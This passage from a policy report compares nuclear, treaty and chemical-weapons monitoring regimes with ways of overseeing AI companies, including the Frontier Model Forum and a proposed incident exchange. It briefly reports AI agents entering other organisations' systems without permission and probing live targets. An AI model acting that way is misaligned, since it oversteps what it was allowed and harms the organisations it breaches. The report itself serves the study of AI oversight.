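The nuclear industry's system is a closer comparison for AI companies, because it withholds its assessments of companies from the public. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO inspects each nuclear plant with a team that includes staff from other utilities. It rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares lessons from incidents with operators.

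Joseph Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* why competitors and neighbours accepted this. After Three Mile Island, utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. Even a well-run utility therefore had a direct interest in the safety of the worst-run plant in the country. This is the case in the earlier model of collective reputation where outsiders blame the whole group but its members know who is at fault.

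INPO used that knowledge to embarrass executives in private. It presented its assessments at a yearly meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly rated company sat among colleagues who knew the rating and could suffer from its consequences. Their disapproval was harder to ignore than criticism from a newspaper that did not understand reactors.

However, peer pressure sometimes failed without help from a regulator. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years without enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's leaders that its management was to blame, and senior executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended heavily on the NRC, because utilities knew the regulator could step in if they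 did not satisfy their peers.

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also gives utilities a financial incentive. It requires plants to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can cost a utility money even though the public never sees it.

INPO voluntarily gave the NRC some of its incident reports on condition that the NRC not release them. A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain the reports and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. The court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally make public. People living near a plant can still read the NRC's own inspection findings, which it publishes with the plant's name.

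American reactors became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

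### What AI companies share in private

The agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 resembles INPO's exchange of lessons, without the inspections or ratings. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have been testing the arrangement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as a new jailbreak
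- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making biological weapons

A member may use the information it receives only for listed safety and security purposes. If OpenAI warned Anthropic about a jailbreak, for instance, Anthropic could test its own models for the same weakness and train them to resist it. The restriction makes sharing less risky for competing companies. Most American utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could help another plant without losing business to it.

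The agreement does not require members to report every incident, and the Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The Forum has not said how many warnings its members have exchanged. It is also unclear whether Google told other members about Gemini's breaches in the seven weeks before the public found out. If it did, the agreement may have worked as intended, but if not, companies that used the same testing contractor missed a useful warning.

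Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body closer to INPO. A Hindi-language article by ETV Bharat (2026) relays a report by The Information about a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would be separate from government and turn the companies' public safety promises into practical standards. The companies hope to open it by early 2027. In September they were still considering whether it should evaluate models itself. Without evaluations, it would not know which member had safety problems like those at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

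### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a more direct attempt to copy ASRS. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published the proposal for comment on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed shortly after the Hugging Face attack.

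Members would have to report when an AI system enters somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also have to report some near misses and keep detailed records of what the agent did. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a draft rule that a company's belief that an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". Under SAFE, Google would have had to report Gemini's breaches even though the model stopped each time it detected a real company's systems.

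The Medicare breach shows how the timetable might work. OpenAI is not a member, but suppose it had been, and that the timetable started on 12 August, when it had recorded the breach internally.

| Step under SAFE | Deadline | Date in the Medicare case | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | Soon after 12 August | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September |
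| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days | 18 August | No such body existed |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | 11 September | The Prime Minister announced the breach by 24 September |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 10 November | No equivalent duty |

Cybersecurity Dive reports that a separate rule would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. A company that publishes an account of its own incident will normally identify itself, so the 30-day publication rule makes SAFE more open than its confidential first report suggests. But publication is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that wanted to avoid publicity could interpret those words broadly.

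SAFE's supporters describe ASRS, the aviation system they use as a model, inaccurately in ways that affect SAFE's design. The Linux Foundation says that ASRS analyses flight accidents, but ASRS excludes them. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software controlling an agent could serve as its flight recorder, but flight recorders are mainly used by accident investigators, whereas ASRS relies on what people write and say. Several of the events SAFE covers are successful intrusions, so SAFE would take confidential first reports of the kind of event that in aviation goes to a public investigator.

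Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but thinks it lacks an equivalent of NASA, because participating organisations would run it and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He also suggests that withholding a finding "subject to safety considerations" might protect the company whose system failed rather than the users still exposed to the fault. He proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company concerned does not decide alone.

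Pilots file reports partly because they receive limited immunity. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubts that legislators would offer the same to AI companies after the incidents of 2026. SAFE does not formally protect members that disclose damaging details, and it could not promise protection on a regulator's behalf. California's Attorney General, who subpoenaed OpenAI, could presumably ask for the company's SAFE reports too. Accascina replied to Flores that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

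The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September, and there has been no public sign of its adoption since. In October the alliance had more than 100 members, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not among them, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked whether members would share information with rivals, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford pointed to how many had joined. A large membership shows interest but is weak evidence of what members will report. The four absent companies also develop many of the models whose failures SAFE would need to study.

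### Which conditions AI meets

Confidential reporting in aviation and nuclear power depends on other institutions, most of which AI lacks.

| Condition | US aviation | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient that cannot punish | NASA | INPO, though its ratings affect premiums | Partly: the Forum and SAFE have no legal powers, but industry runs both |
| Benefit to whoever reports | Waived penalties | Advice from other operators | Warnings from other members, but no legal protection |
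| Someone else who may notice | Controllers with radar | INPO teams and NRC inspectors | Sometimes a victim or outside evaluator |
| Regulator that can stop operations | FAA | NRC | California's reporting office has no clear power to do so |
| Public investigation of serious cases | NTSB | NRC | No permanent investigator |
| Lessons available outside the industry | Yes, in an open database | Few of INPO's, but the NRC publishes its own | Not from the Forum; SAFE might publish some |

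AI companies can store a nearly complete record of what an agent did, which is an advantage over relying on a pilot's memory. But outsiders can see much less of what an AI agent does than of what an aircraft does. An air traffic controller may notice an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, which gives the pilot a reason to report first. By contrast, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed anything.

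The small number of frontier developers also makes NASA's method of removing identities harder to copy. Thousands of people send reports to ASRS each month, so removing names can conceal which pilot sent one. Even with the names removed, readers of a report about a frontier model could narrow its source to four or five companies.

A disaster caused by one AI company could bring restrictions on all of them. But California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A company that expects its rivals to face the consequences of their own failures, or even expects to gain their customers, has less reason to help them improve than a nuclear utility had after Three Mile Island.

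A public body could be the missing neutral recipient. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Congress create a voluntary reporting hub for AI, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not punish companies. It estimates the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. People could choose to file reports with their identity known only to the hub's staff, and employees would be legally protected from retaliation. These protections are closer to ASRS than SAFE is, because they would cover an engineer who admitted a mistake or reported a danger but would not promise to hide the company's name after an accident.

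## When do treaty monitors name a state?

Governments also accept outside monitoring, and some treaties have rules about when a monitor may publicly criticise a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps most of what its nuclear inspectors learn confidential, but its governing board can vote to take a case further. A European committee that inspects prisons normally publishes a report only when the state asks it to. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, routinely name states that exceed its limits. All three monitors know which state they are examining, unlike investigators of a chemical attack, who may first have to establish who carried it out.

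### What nuclear inspectors keep confidential

Most states without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and visit plants that may contain commercial secrets. The model for these agreements, in use since the early 1970s, forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns or pass it to other states. The main exception is that the IAEA may give details about a particular state to its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, but only as far as it needs to do its job.

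According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency evaluates all relevant information about each state and reports its conclusions to the Board every year. The public receives only part of this report. In both the *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) and the *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA asked the Board to take note of the whole document but release only its main statement, with a background section and summary. Copies of both reports have still appeared on the blog Arms Control Law.

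The published statement groups states by the kind of conclusion the IAEA could reach. If a state has accepted wider inspections, the IAEA may conclude that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If it has not, the IAEA can normally vouch only for the material the state declared. This narrower conclusion may reflect only how much the inspectors were allowed to see, so it is not an accusation. Readers will learn less from California's annual summary of AI incidents, because it will not show which companies California examined or how thoroughly.

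### How Iran's case reached the Security Council

Under the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, inspectors in a more serious case report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must call on the state to put matters right and must report the breach to all IAEA members, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly.

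Iran's case took much longer than this description suggests. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Natanz the following February and sent the Board his first written report on Iran's failures in June.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2003 | ElBaradei reports that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and facilities |
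| 12 September 2003 | The Board gives Iran until the end of October to correct its failures |
| 10 November 2003 | ElBaradei reports that Iran has admitted to 18 years of work on enriching uranium with centrifuges |
| 26 November 2003 | The Board deplores Iran's "failures and breaches" but does not refer the case to the Security Council |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board formally finds non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions |
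| 4 February 2006 | The Board votes 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council |
| 31 July 2006 | The Security Council demands that Iran suspend enrichment |
| 23 December 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions |

The IAEA Board had most of the important facts by November 2003, but it did not call them non-compliance for almost two years. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. Referring Iran to the UN Security Council might have ended that cooperation. Waiting also let the Board keep referral as a threat. The Board made its formal finding after Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, and referred the case after Iran restarted enrichment research in January 2006.

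The Statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, so it is debatable whether the Board was allowed to wait. The Board treated Libya differently. Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme in December 2003 and agreed to dismantle it. In March 2004, the Board found that Libya had been in non-compliance, praised its cooperation, and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. A formal finding therefore did not have to lead to punishment.

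Iran's name was public throughout. The Board delayed its judgement, and Iran could not veto it. But the Board's members are governments with their own interests, so the outcome depended partly on politics. Russia and China, for example, abstained in September 2005 and voted for referral five months later.

A case becomes much more open once it reaches this stage. In 2024 the Board ordered a full assessment of Iran's past and present nuclear activities, and the IAEA delivered it as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A September 2025 IAEA report with the same title is marked "For official use only", but anyone can download it from the IAEA's website. The Director General also no longer waits for the Board to pass on his findings. He sent the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) to the Board and the Security Council at the same time.

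### Prison inspectors and the state's right to publish

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) inspects prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and other places where people are held against their will. It works under the *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987), a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The convention gives the CPT unlimited access to these places and lets it interview detainees in private. The CPT notifies a state before visiting. The state can object to a particular time or place only in exceptional circumstances, such as serious disorder in a prison, and must then help to arrange an alternative.

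In return for this access, states get confidentiality. The committee sends its report to the government and may not publish it without the government's consent. If the government asks the committee to publish the report, it must do so, with any comments the government has made.

States usually ask for their reports to be published. The country figures in the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) add up to 546 reports sent by the end of 2025, of which about 500 had been published. Half of the 46 unpublished reports concerned Russia, which had allowed only 4 of its 27 to be published.

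A state can also agree in advance to the publication of every future report. In 2025, San Marino became the 18th state to do so, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed early in 2026. These states give up the chance to read the findings before deciding whether to allow publication. In the earlier example of an evaluator that lost half of the companies with serious problems before publication, a similar commitment from those companies would have kept their results in the report.

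States that consent to publication only after a visit can take years to do so. In October 2026, CPT (2026) news items announced the release of four reports on Türkiye, including those on visits in 2018 and 2021. Patients' families therefore waited eight years to read what the inspectors found in five psychiatric hospitals. Albania has accepted automatic publication, and the report on a visit that ended on 2 February 2026 was public by 17 September.

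The committee leaves names out of some of its own findings. Its general report for 2025 describes a prison where four people shared a cell of 6 square metres, and notes "clear regression" in one country on police violence used to obtain confessions, but names neither the prison nor the country. The committee does list all the places it visited that year, in 20 countries, and most of the individual reports will probably become public, so readers may eventually be able to identify both.

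The general report also shows how many reports each state has received and how many it has released. Readers therefore know that Russia kept 23 reports secret, though they cannot see what those reports contain.

### Twelve public statements

The committee can still issue a public statement about a state that refuses to publish, if that state "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation". The state must first have a chance to give its views, but it cannot veto the statement. Two-thirds of the committee's members must agree, which would take 28 votes with the 42 members it had at the end of 2025.

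The CPT says it regards public statements as a last resort. Its *Public statements* lists eleven from 1992 to July 2024, and CPT (2024) records a twelfth, on Russia, that November. The committee had made 569 visits by November 2026, according to its *Preventing torture in Europe* (2026), so it has issued about one statement for every 47 visits.

| State | Public statements | What followed |
|---|---|---|
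| Turkey (now Türkiye) | 1992, 1996 | It remained in the system and released four more reports in October 2026 |
| Russia | 2001, 2003, 2007, 2019, 2024 | It gave notice of withdrawal in October 2025 and left on 1 November 2026 |
| Greece | 2011 | It presented a five-year prison reform programme in 2025, but overcrowding and staff shortages persist |
| Bulgaria | 2015, 2021 | It has accepted automatic publication, and talks on its prisons continue |
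| Belgium | 2017 | It passed a law in 2019 to guarantee basic prison services during strikes |
| Azerbaijan | 2024 | It received another visit in autumn 2025 and held high-level talks with the committee in April 2026 |

Most governments continued to work with the committee after it had criticised them publicly. Azerbaijan let the committee's inspectors back in 14 months later (CPT 2025). The table does not show that the statements caused any of the events it lists. Belgium's law addressed the problem the committee had criticised, the treatment of prisoners during staff strikes, but prison reform in Belgium had other supporters too. In Greece, the committee was still finding serious overcrowding 14 years after its statement.

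Russia is the exception, but its departure is hard to attribute to the public statements. It had already left the Council of Europe in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Meduza's *Putin signs law finalizing Russia's withdrawal from European anti-torture convention* (2025) reports the official explanation that the Council of Europe had blocked the election of Russian members to the committee. The committee had made 30 visits to Russia since 1998, but none after 2021.

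Those visits may have done some good even though the public could read few of the reports. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Quit Europe's Anti-Torture Convention* (2025) quotes a Russian rights group, Crew Against Torture, as saying that the convention had helped ease prison overcrowding. If so, confidential criticism had some effect on a government that resisted publicity. The Council of Europe (2025) concluded that Russia would no longer accept any independent outside oversight of places of detention after it withdrew from the convention.

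A state that withdraws must give a year's notice, and its obligations continue during that year. The public therefore knew in advance when Russia would leave. A company that used METR's silent exit would have given no such notice.

### The Montreal Protocol names states and offers help

Under the Montreal Protocol, states report their production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty sets limits for each type of chemical, so officials can often identify a breach by comparing a state's reported figures with its limits. In 2025, for example, Israel reported itself for exceeding its 2024 limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* gives its consumption as 4.33 tons and its limit as 1.6, both weighted by the harm the chemicals do to the ozone layer.

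A case can begin when a state reports itself, as Israel did, when another state complains about it, or when the treaty's Ozone Secretariat notices a problem in the data. When the secretariat finds the problem, it asks the state for an explanation. If the state does not answer within three months, or a longer period if circumstances require it, the secretariat includes the matter in its report to the annual meeting of all the parties, so a state cannot keep a case private by ignoring the question. When one state complains about another, the secretariat has at most six months to pass the complaint to the Implementation Committee, which considers possible breaches.

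The committee has ten member states. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance Procedure*, the committee gathers information and makes recommendations, and the parties then decide how to encourage compliance, including by helping the state concerned. A state whose case is before the committee cannot take part in drafting or adopting the recommendation.

The committee's public documents name states even for small lapses. The Ozone Secretariat's agenda for the committee's 74th meeting lists eight states with unresolved questions about data reporting, including Iceland, San Marino and North Korea. According to the secretariat's notes, the committee had five cases of possible non-compliance before it at its 75th meeting in 2025. One state had already submitted a plan to return to compliance, and another had promised one. Being named probably carries less stigma when the parties name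 so many states for such ordinary reasons.

Treaty monitors can name a state without publishing all the evidence. Anyone may request the committee's reports, but these must leave out information that a state supplied in confidence. A chemical manufacturer's commercial data can therefore stay secret even when the public knows which country has exceeded its limit.

Aid makes it easier for states to admit a problem. The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to replace harmful chemicals, and its staff brief the committee on the aid they are giving. In 1995 Russia and four other countries in eastern Europe warned that they could not stop using certain chemicals on time. The parties supported international aid for Russia but restricted its exports of these chemicals, and they adopted the decision over Russia's objections. Russia closed its last factories making chlorofluorocarbons,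 the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of 2000, with money from an international fund called the Global Environment Facility and from other donors.

The parties can also issue a warning or suspend some of a state's rights under the treaty. *New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* discusses suspension as one way to press states to comply with environmental treaties. But suspending rights can also give a state less reason to stay in a treaty, which may be why the parties have relied mainly on plans, deadlines and assistance.

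### Who decides, and whether the state can prevent it

The three regimes give the decision about publicity to different people.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Prison visits | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make a case public? | The Board of Governors | The state, for a visit report; two-thirds of the committee, for a public statement | The Implementation Committee, in its reports, and the parties, in their decisions |
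| What leads to public criticism? | Undeclared material or activities, or too little cooperation with inspectors | Refusal to cooperate or improve conditions | Consumption above a limit, missing data or an unanswered question |
| Can the state block it? | No, but it may gain time by cooperating | It can block a visit report but not a public statement | No |
| What usually stays confidential? | Most details about individual states | The visit report, until the state agrees to publication | Data supplied in confidence |

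The prison committee gives states the most control over detailed findings, but it also has an independent way to warn the public. Its members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The IAEA's Board consists of governments, which may want to protect an ally or keep negotiations going. Governments also make the decisions under the Montreal Protocol, but they have less room to argue when the question is numerical, such as whether 4.33 is more than 1.6.

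All three regimes can impose consequences on a state that stays silent. Iran's failures to cooperate led to stronger resolutions, a state that ignores the prison committee risks a public statement, and one that ignores the ozone secretariat will be named in a report. An AI evaluator could do the same without publishing any secrets. Before an assessment began, it could announce which companies had agreed to take part and reserve the right to say later that one had stopped cooperating.

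### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

In the best-known comparison between AI oversight and treaty monitoring, three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems, with the authority to inspect them and require audits. They did not say when such a body should make its findings public. The IAEA's record suggests this would be one of the hardest questions, because its inspectors established the main facts about Iran long before its Board agreed on what to do with them.

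An AI inspectorate might also find it much harder to establish the facts than a nuclear one, because uranium has to come from somewhere and leaves physical traces, whereas a copy of a model may leave inspectors very little to find. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor and control AI systems while people are using them, including under an agreement between states. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a technically advanced state that operated the systems itself and wanted to evade the rules. For lessons from existing monitoring systems, Ansari looked at banking, drug safety and aviation, where reports come mostly from companies and individuals.

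Treaty monitors offer confidentiality to persuade governments to let them in, because a state has to agree before a treaty can bind it and can usually withdraw later. This reason applies only partly to AI companies, since a legislature can bind a company without its agreement. California could have required its officials to publish the name of every developer that reported a serious incident, and the companies would have had to obey or stop doing the business that the law covers. Legislators who promise confidentiality therefore need another justification, such as the public safety reasons California gave.

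Voluntary evaluators are much more like the prison committee. METR also depends on consent, and companies' redaction rights resemble a government's right to withhold a visit report. But in its 2026 pilot, METR had no equivalent of the committee's power to make a public statement about a participant that refuses to improve.

Unlike a state that the committee criticises for its prisons, an AI company that is named can also lose customers to a rival within days. This gives companies a stronger reason than most states have to resist being named. Competition also makes it risky to copy the IAEA's Board or the ozone committee, whose members judge one another. If five AI companies voted on whether to name a sixth, some might vote yes to damage a competitor, and others might vote no in the hope of similar treatment later.

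The Montreal Protocol's approach would be the hardest to apply to AI companies, because it depends on every state reporting the same kind of figure, and AI companies' incident counts are not yet comparable. Regulators could start with duties that are easier to check, such as filing a report on time or answering a question within three months, and name the companies that fail to meet them.

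## What happens when responsibility is disputed?

Unlike nuclear or prison inspectors, investigators of a chemical attack may prove what weapon was used without knowing who used it. In Syria, governments also disagreed about whether inspectors should try to find out. Several bodies investigated attacks there under different mandates, some of which allowed them to establish that an attack had happened but not to say who was responsible.

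### Ghouta, 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. The government and the rebels blamed each other. A United Nations team was already in the city to look into earlier allegations, but the Secretary-General had not authorized it to investigate who was responsible, according to Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013).

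The team had only seven and a half hours in the affected areas, and a sniper fired on its convoy. The team still collected 30 environmental samples and examined 36 survivors (United Nations, 2013). Two laboratories tested blood from 34 of the survivors. One found signs of sarin in 85 per cent of the samples, and the other in 91 per cent.

The team also kept a chain of custody, a record of everyone who holds a piece of evidence from the moment of collection. At least one inspector kept possession of the samples until the handover to laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, which Syrian representatives witnessed. This made it hard to claim later that someone had swapped the samples. The record could not cover what happened before the team arrived, and the inspectors warned that people had already moved rocket fragments at one site.

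The UN team found "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had contained sarin. It did not say who had fired them, but it published the rockets' measurements and the direction from which some had probably come. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Human Rights Watch used the trajectories to suggest that the rockets came from a Syrian Republican Guard base. In its *Press Release Regarding the Report of the UN Investigation Mission* (2013), Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledged that the report named nobody because the team's mandate was limited, but said the report's contents "leave no room for doubt" that the regime was responsible.

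Leaving out the attacker's name therefore did not prevent accusations. Governments and campaigners made them instead, without having to state a standard of proof or invite a reply from the accused. But the narrow mandate also let the team reach a firm conclusion about sarin within weeks, which readers could accept without taking a side on who fired the rockets. The team could also say when evidence was lacking, and in its final report it could not corroborate two other alleged attacks, according to the American Society of International Law.

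### From fact-finding to attribution

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, created a fact-finding mission for Syria the following year. Like the UN team, the mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible for attacks the mission had confirmed. By late October 2017, it had blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's main ally, rejected its methods and vetoed three attempts to renew its mandate that October and November, so it had to close. The mechanism was vulnerable because it needed the approval of a council in which an ally of the accused had a veto.

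For the next seven months, no international inspectors had a mandate to say who was responsible for a new attack in Syria. During that time, on 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a town in Ghouta that government forces were trying to recapture. iNFOnews' *Chemical watchdog chief expresses confidence in Douma report* reports that the United States, Britain and France blamed Syria and launched air strikes. The strikes took place on 14 April, a week before the fact-finding mission collected its first samples at the two main sites.

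On 27 June 2018, the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto, voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff "identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team could investigate only cases where the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and where the joint mechanism had not issued a report. Syria refused to recognise the decision or give the team's coordinator a visa, according to the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019).

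### The case against the Syrian air force

The attribution team's January 2023 report on Douma concludes that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings (OPCW, 2023). The gas killed 43 people in one building, and the other was empty.

International fact-finding bodies usually use the "reasonable grounds" standard, which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. The table compares it with other common standards, from the least to the most demanding. None of these standards has an official percentage.

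| Standard of proof | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a careful person to believe the claim | The OPCW's fact-finding mission and attribution team |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely to be true than false | Most civil cases in England |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is much more likely to be true than false | The UN team's finding on sarin in Ghouta |
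| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation remains | Criminal trials |

The team used 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and more than 19,000 files. It had to answer Syria and Russia's claim that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack, for example by placing the cylinders by hand and spreading household bleach.

The chemical evidence counted strongly against this. At the building where people died, samples from near the cylinder on the roof contained highly chlorinated compounds, while samples from the street contained less chlorinated ones, as investigators would expect if gas had spread from the cylinder. Someone using bleach to fake this pattern would have had to do it without knowing where inspectors would take samples. Wood from both buildings also contained a chemical signature of chlorine gas that scientists had not yet described in 2018.

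Experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories to find out how the cylinders had arrived. The damage was consistent with drops from at least 175 metres at one building and about 140 metres at the other, but not with someone placing the cylinders by hand. Five Mi-8/17 helicopters left the Dumayr air base between 19:00 and 19:23 that evening, according to flight data. The flight from the base to Douma takes roughly 8 to 15 minutes, and observers saw five helicopters over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38.

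The last step, linking the helicopter to the Syrian air force, was less direct. Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria and had aircraft over Douma. The team had no conclusive information that anyone other than the Syrian air force was flying these helicopters. It also pointed to two similar attacks that it had blamed on Syrian helicopters in earlier reports, but these support the conclusion on Douma only if the earlier findings were right.

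The team did not establish whether one or two helicopters dropped the cylinders, or who gave the order. At least two sources described how officers had requested and arranged the chlorine, but the team could not corroborate this well enough to rely on it. The report still names two generals in its summary of the sources' account. Readers may remember the names and forget that the account was not sufficiently corroborated, so a standard of proof protects people better if it also applies to the decision to name them.

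The OPCW gave the accused a chance to reply. In December 2021 it asked Syria for evidence and offered to meet its representatives wherever they chose, but received no answer. Russia replied to a similar request by saying that the 2018 decision exceeded the OPCW's powers. The OPCW's team still tested the theory that the incident was staged and found no reliable evidence for it. Nobody could re-examine the cylinders because Syria, which had said it was storing them securely, reported in July 2021 that they had been destroyed.

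In remarks published by OPCW (2023), the team's coordinators explained that the organisation's policy-making bodies, not the team, make final findings of non-compliance, and that courts decide criminal responsibility. The member states had already acted on the team's first report, about attacks in 2017, by suspending Syria's voting rights in April 2021. After President Assad fell in December 2024, Syria began to cooperate with inspectors. In July 2026, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on restoring its rights, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

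### Two inspectors who disagreed

In March 2019, nearly four years before the attribution, the fact-finding mission had reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. Two months later a website published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped the mission. He thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft, which suggested that the rebels, who had no aircraft, were responsible.

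The mission's report did not mention his assessment. Al-Bab's *Leaked document revives controversy over Syria chemical attacks* (2019) quotes the OPCW's first reply, which was that the mission considers all relevant information "within the scope of its mandate". Director-General Fernando Arias then told member states that the document "pointed at possible attribution", and that he had therefore sent it to the new attribution team.

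The group that published the leak calls this reason fallacious in *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*. The group was partisan, but its objection has some force. The mission had hired three outside experts to study how the cylinders had landed, and its report included their conclusions. If the mandate covers a finding that a cylinder fell from the air, it must also cover a finding that someone placed it by hand. When only one side has aircraft, a finding that a cylinder fell from the air also implies who dropped it, so a body that may establish what happened but not who was responsible will struggle to separate the two.

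Arias's better answer on the substance was that the three experts had worked independently, used different methods and reached the same conclusions. Henderson had played a minor supporting role and had not seen their work, the laboratory results or the witness interviews, according to OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020).

The second dissenter, Brendan Whelan, wrote most of a draft of more than 100 pages in 2018. The OPCW released parts of it as a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis. The OPCW says he agreed to the published version in writing. After leaving, he claimed the organisation had manipulated evidence to reach a "pre-ordained" conclusion. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a blog post very critical of the dissenters, points out that his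 draft listed a non-chemical incident only as one possible explanation of the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack.

Russia took up the dissent. At an informal meeting of Security Council members in early 2020, Henderson said the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred by the time of the interim report, according to the summary in United Nations (2020). Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that the investigative website Bellingcat and other independent experts reviewed the leaked documents and concluded they did not undermine the mission's report.

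The OPCW's inquiry into the leaks found that both men had breached confidentiality, but did not find enough evidence that either had given the assessment to the website. It called them "Inspector A" and "Inspector B" to protect their identities and right to due process, but Al-Bab notes that people inside and outside the organisation already knew who they were. An international employment tribunal later awarded Whelan 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured him. Whelan (2026) says the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its decision to sanction him. The tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

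The attribution team answered the main technical objections. It found that the hole in one roof was large enough for the cylinder to pass through, and that the cylinder could have bounced off the floor onto the bed where inspectors found it. A toxicologist with no previous involvement in the case concluded that the symptoms were consistent with a rapid release of chlorine.

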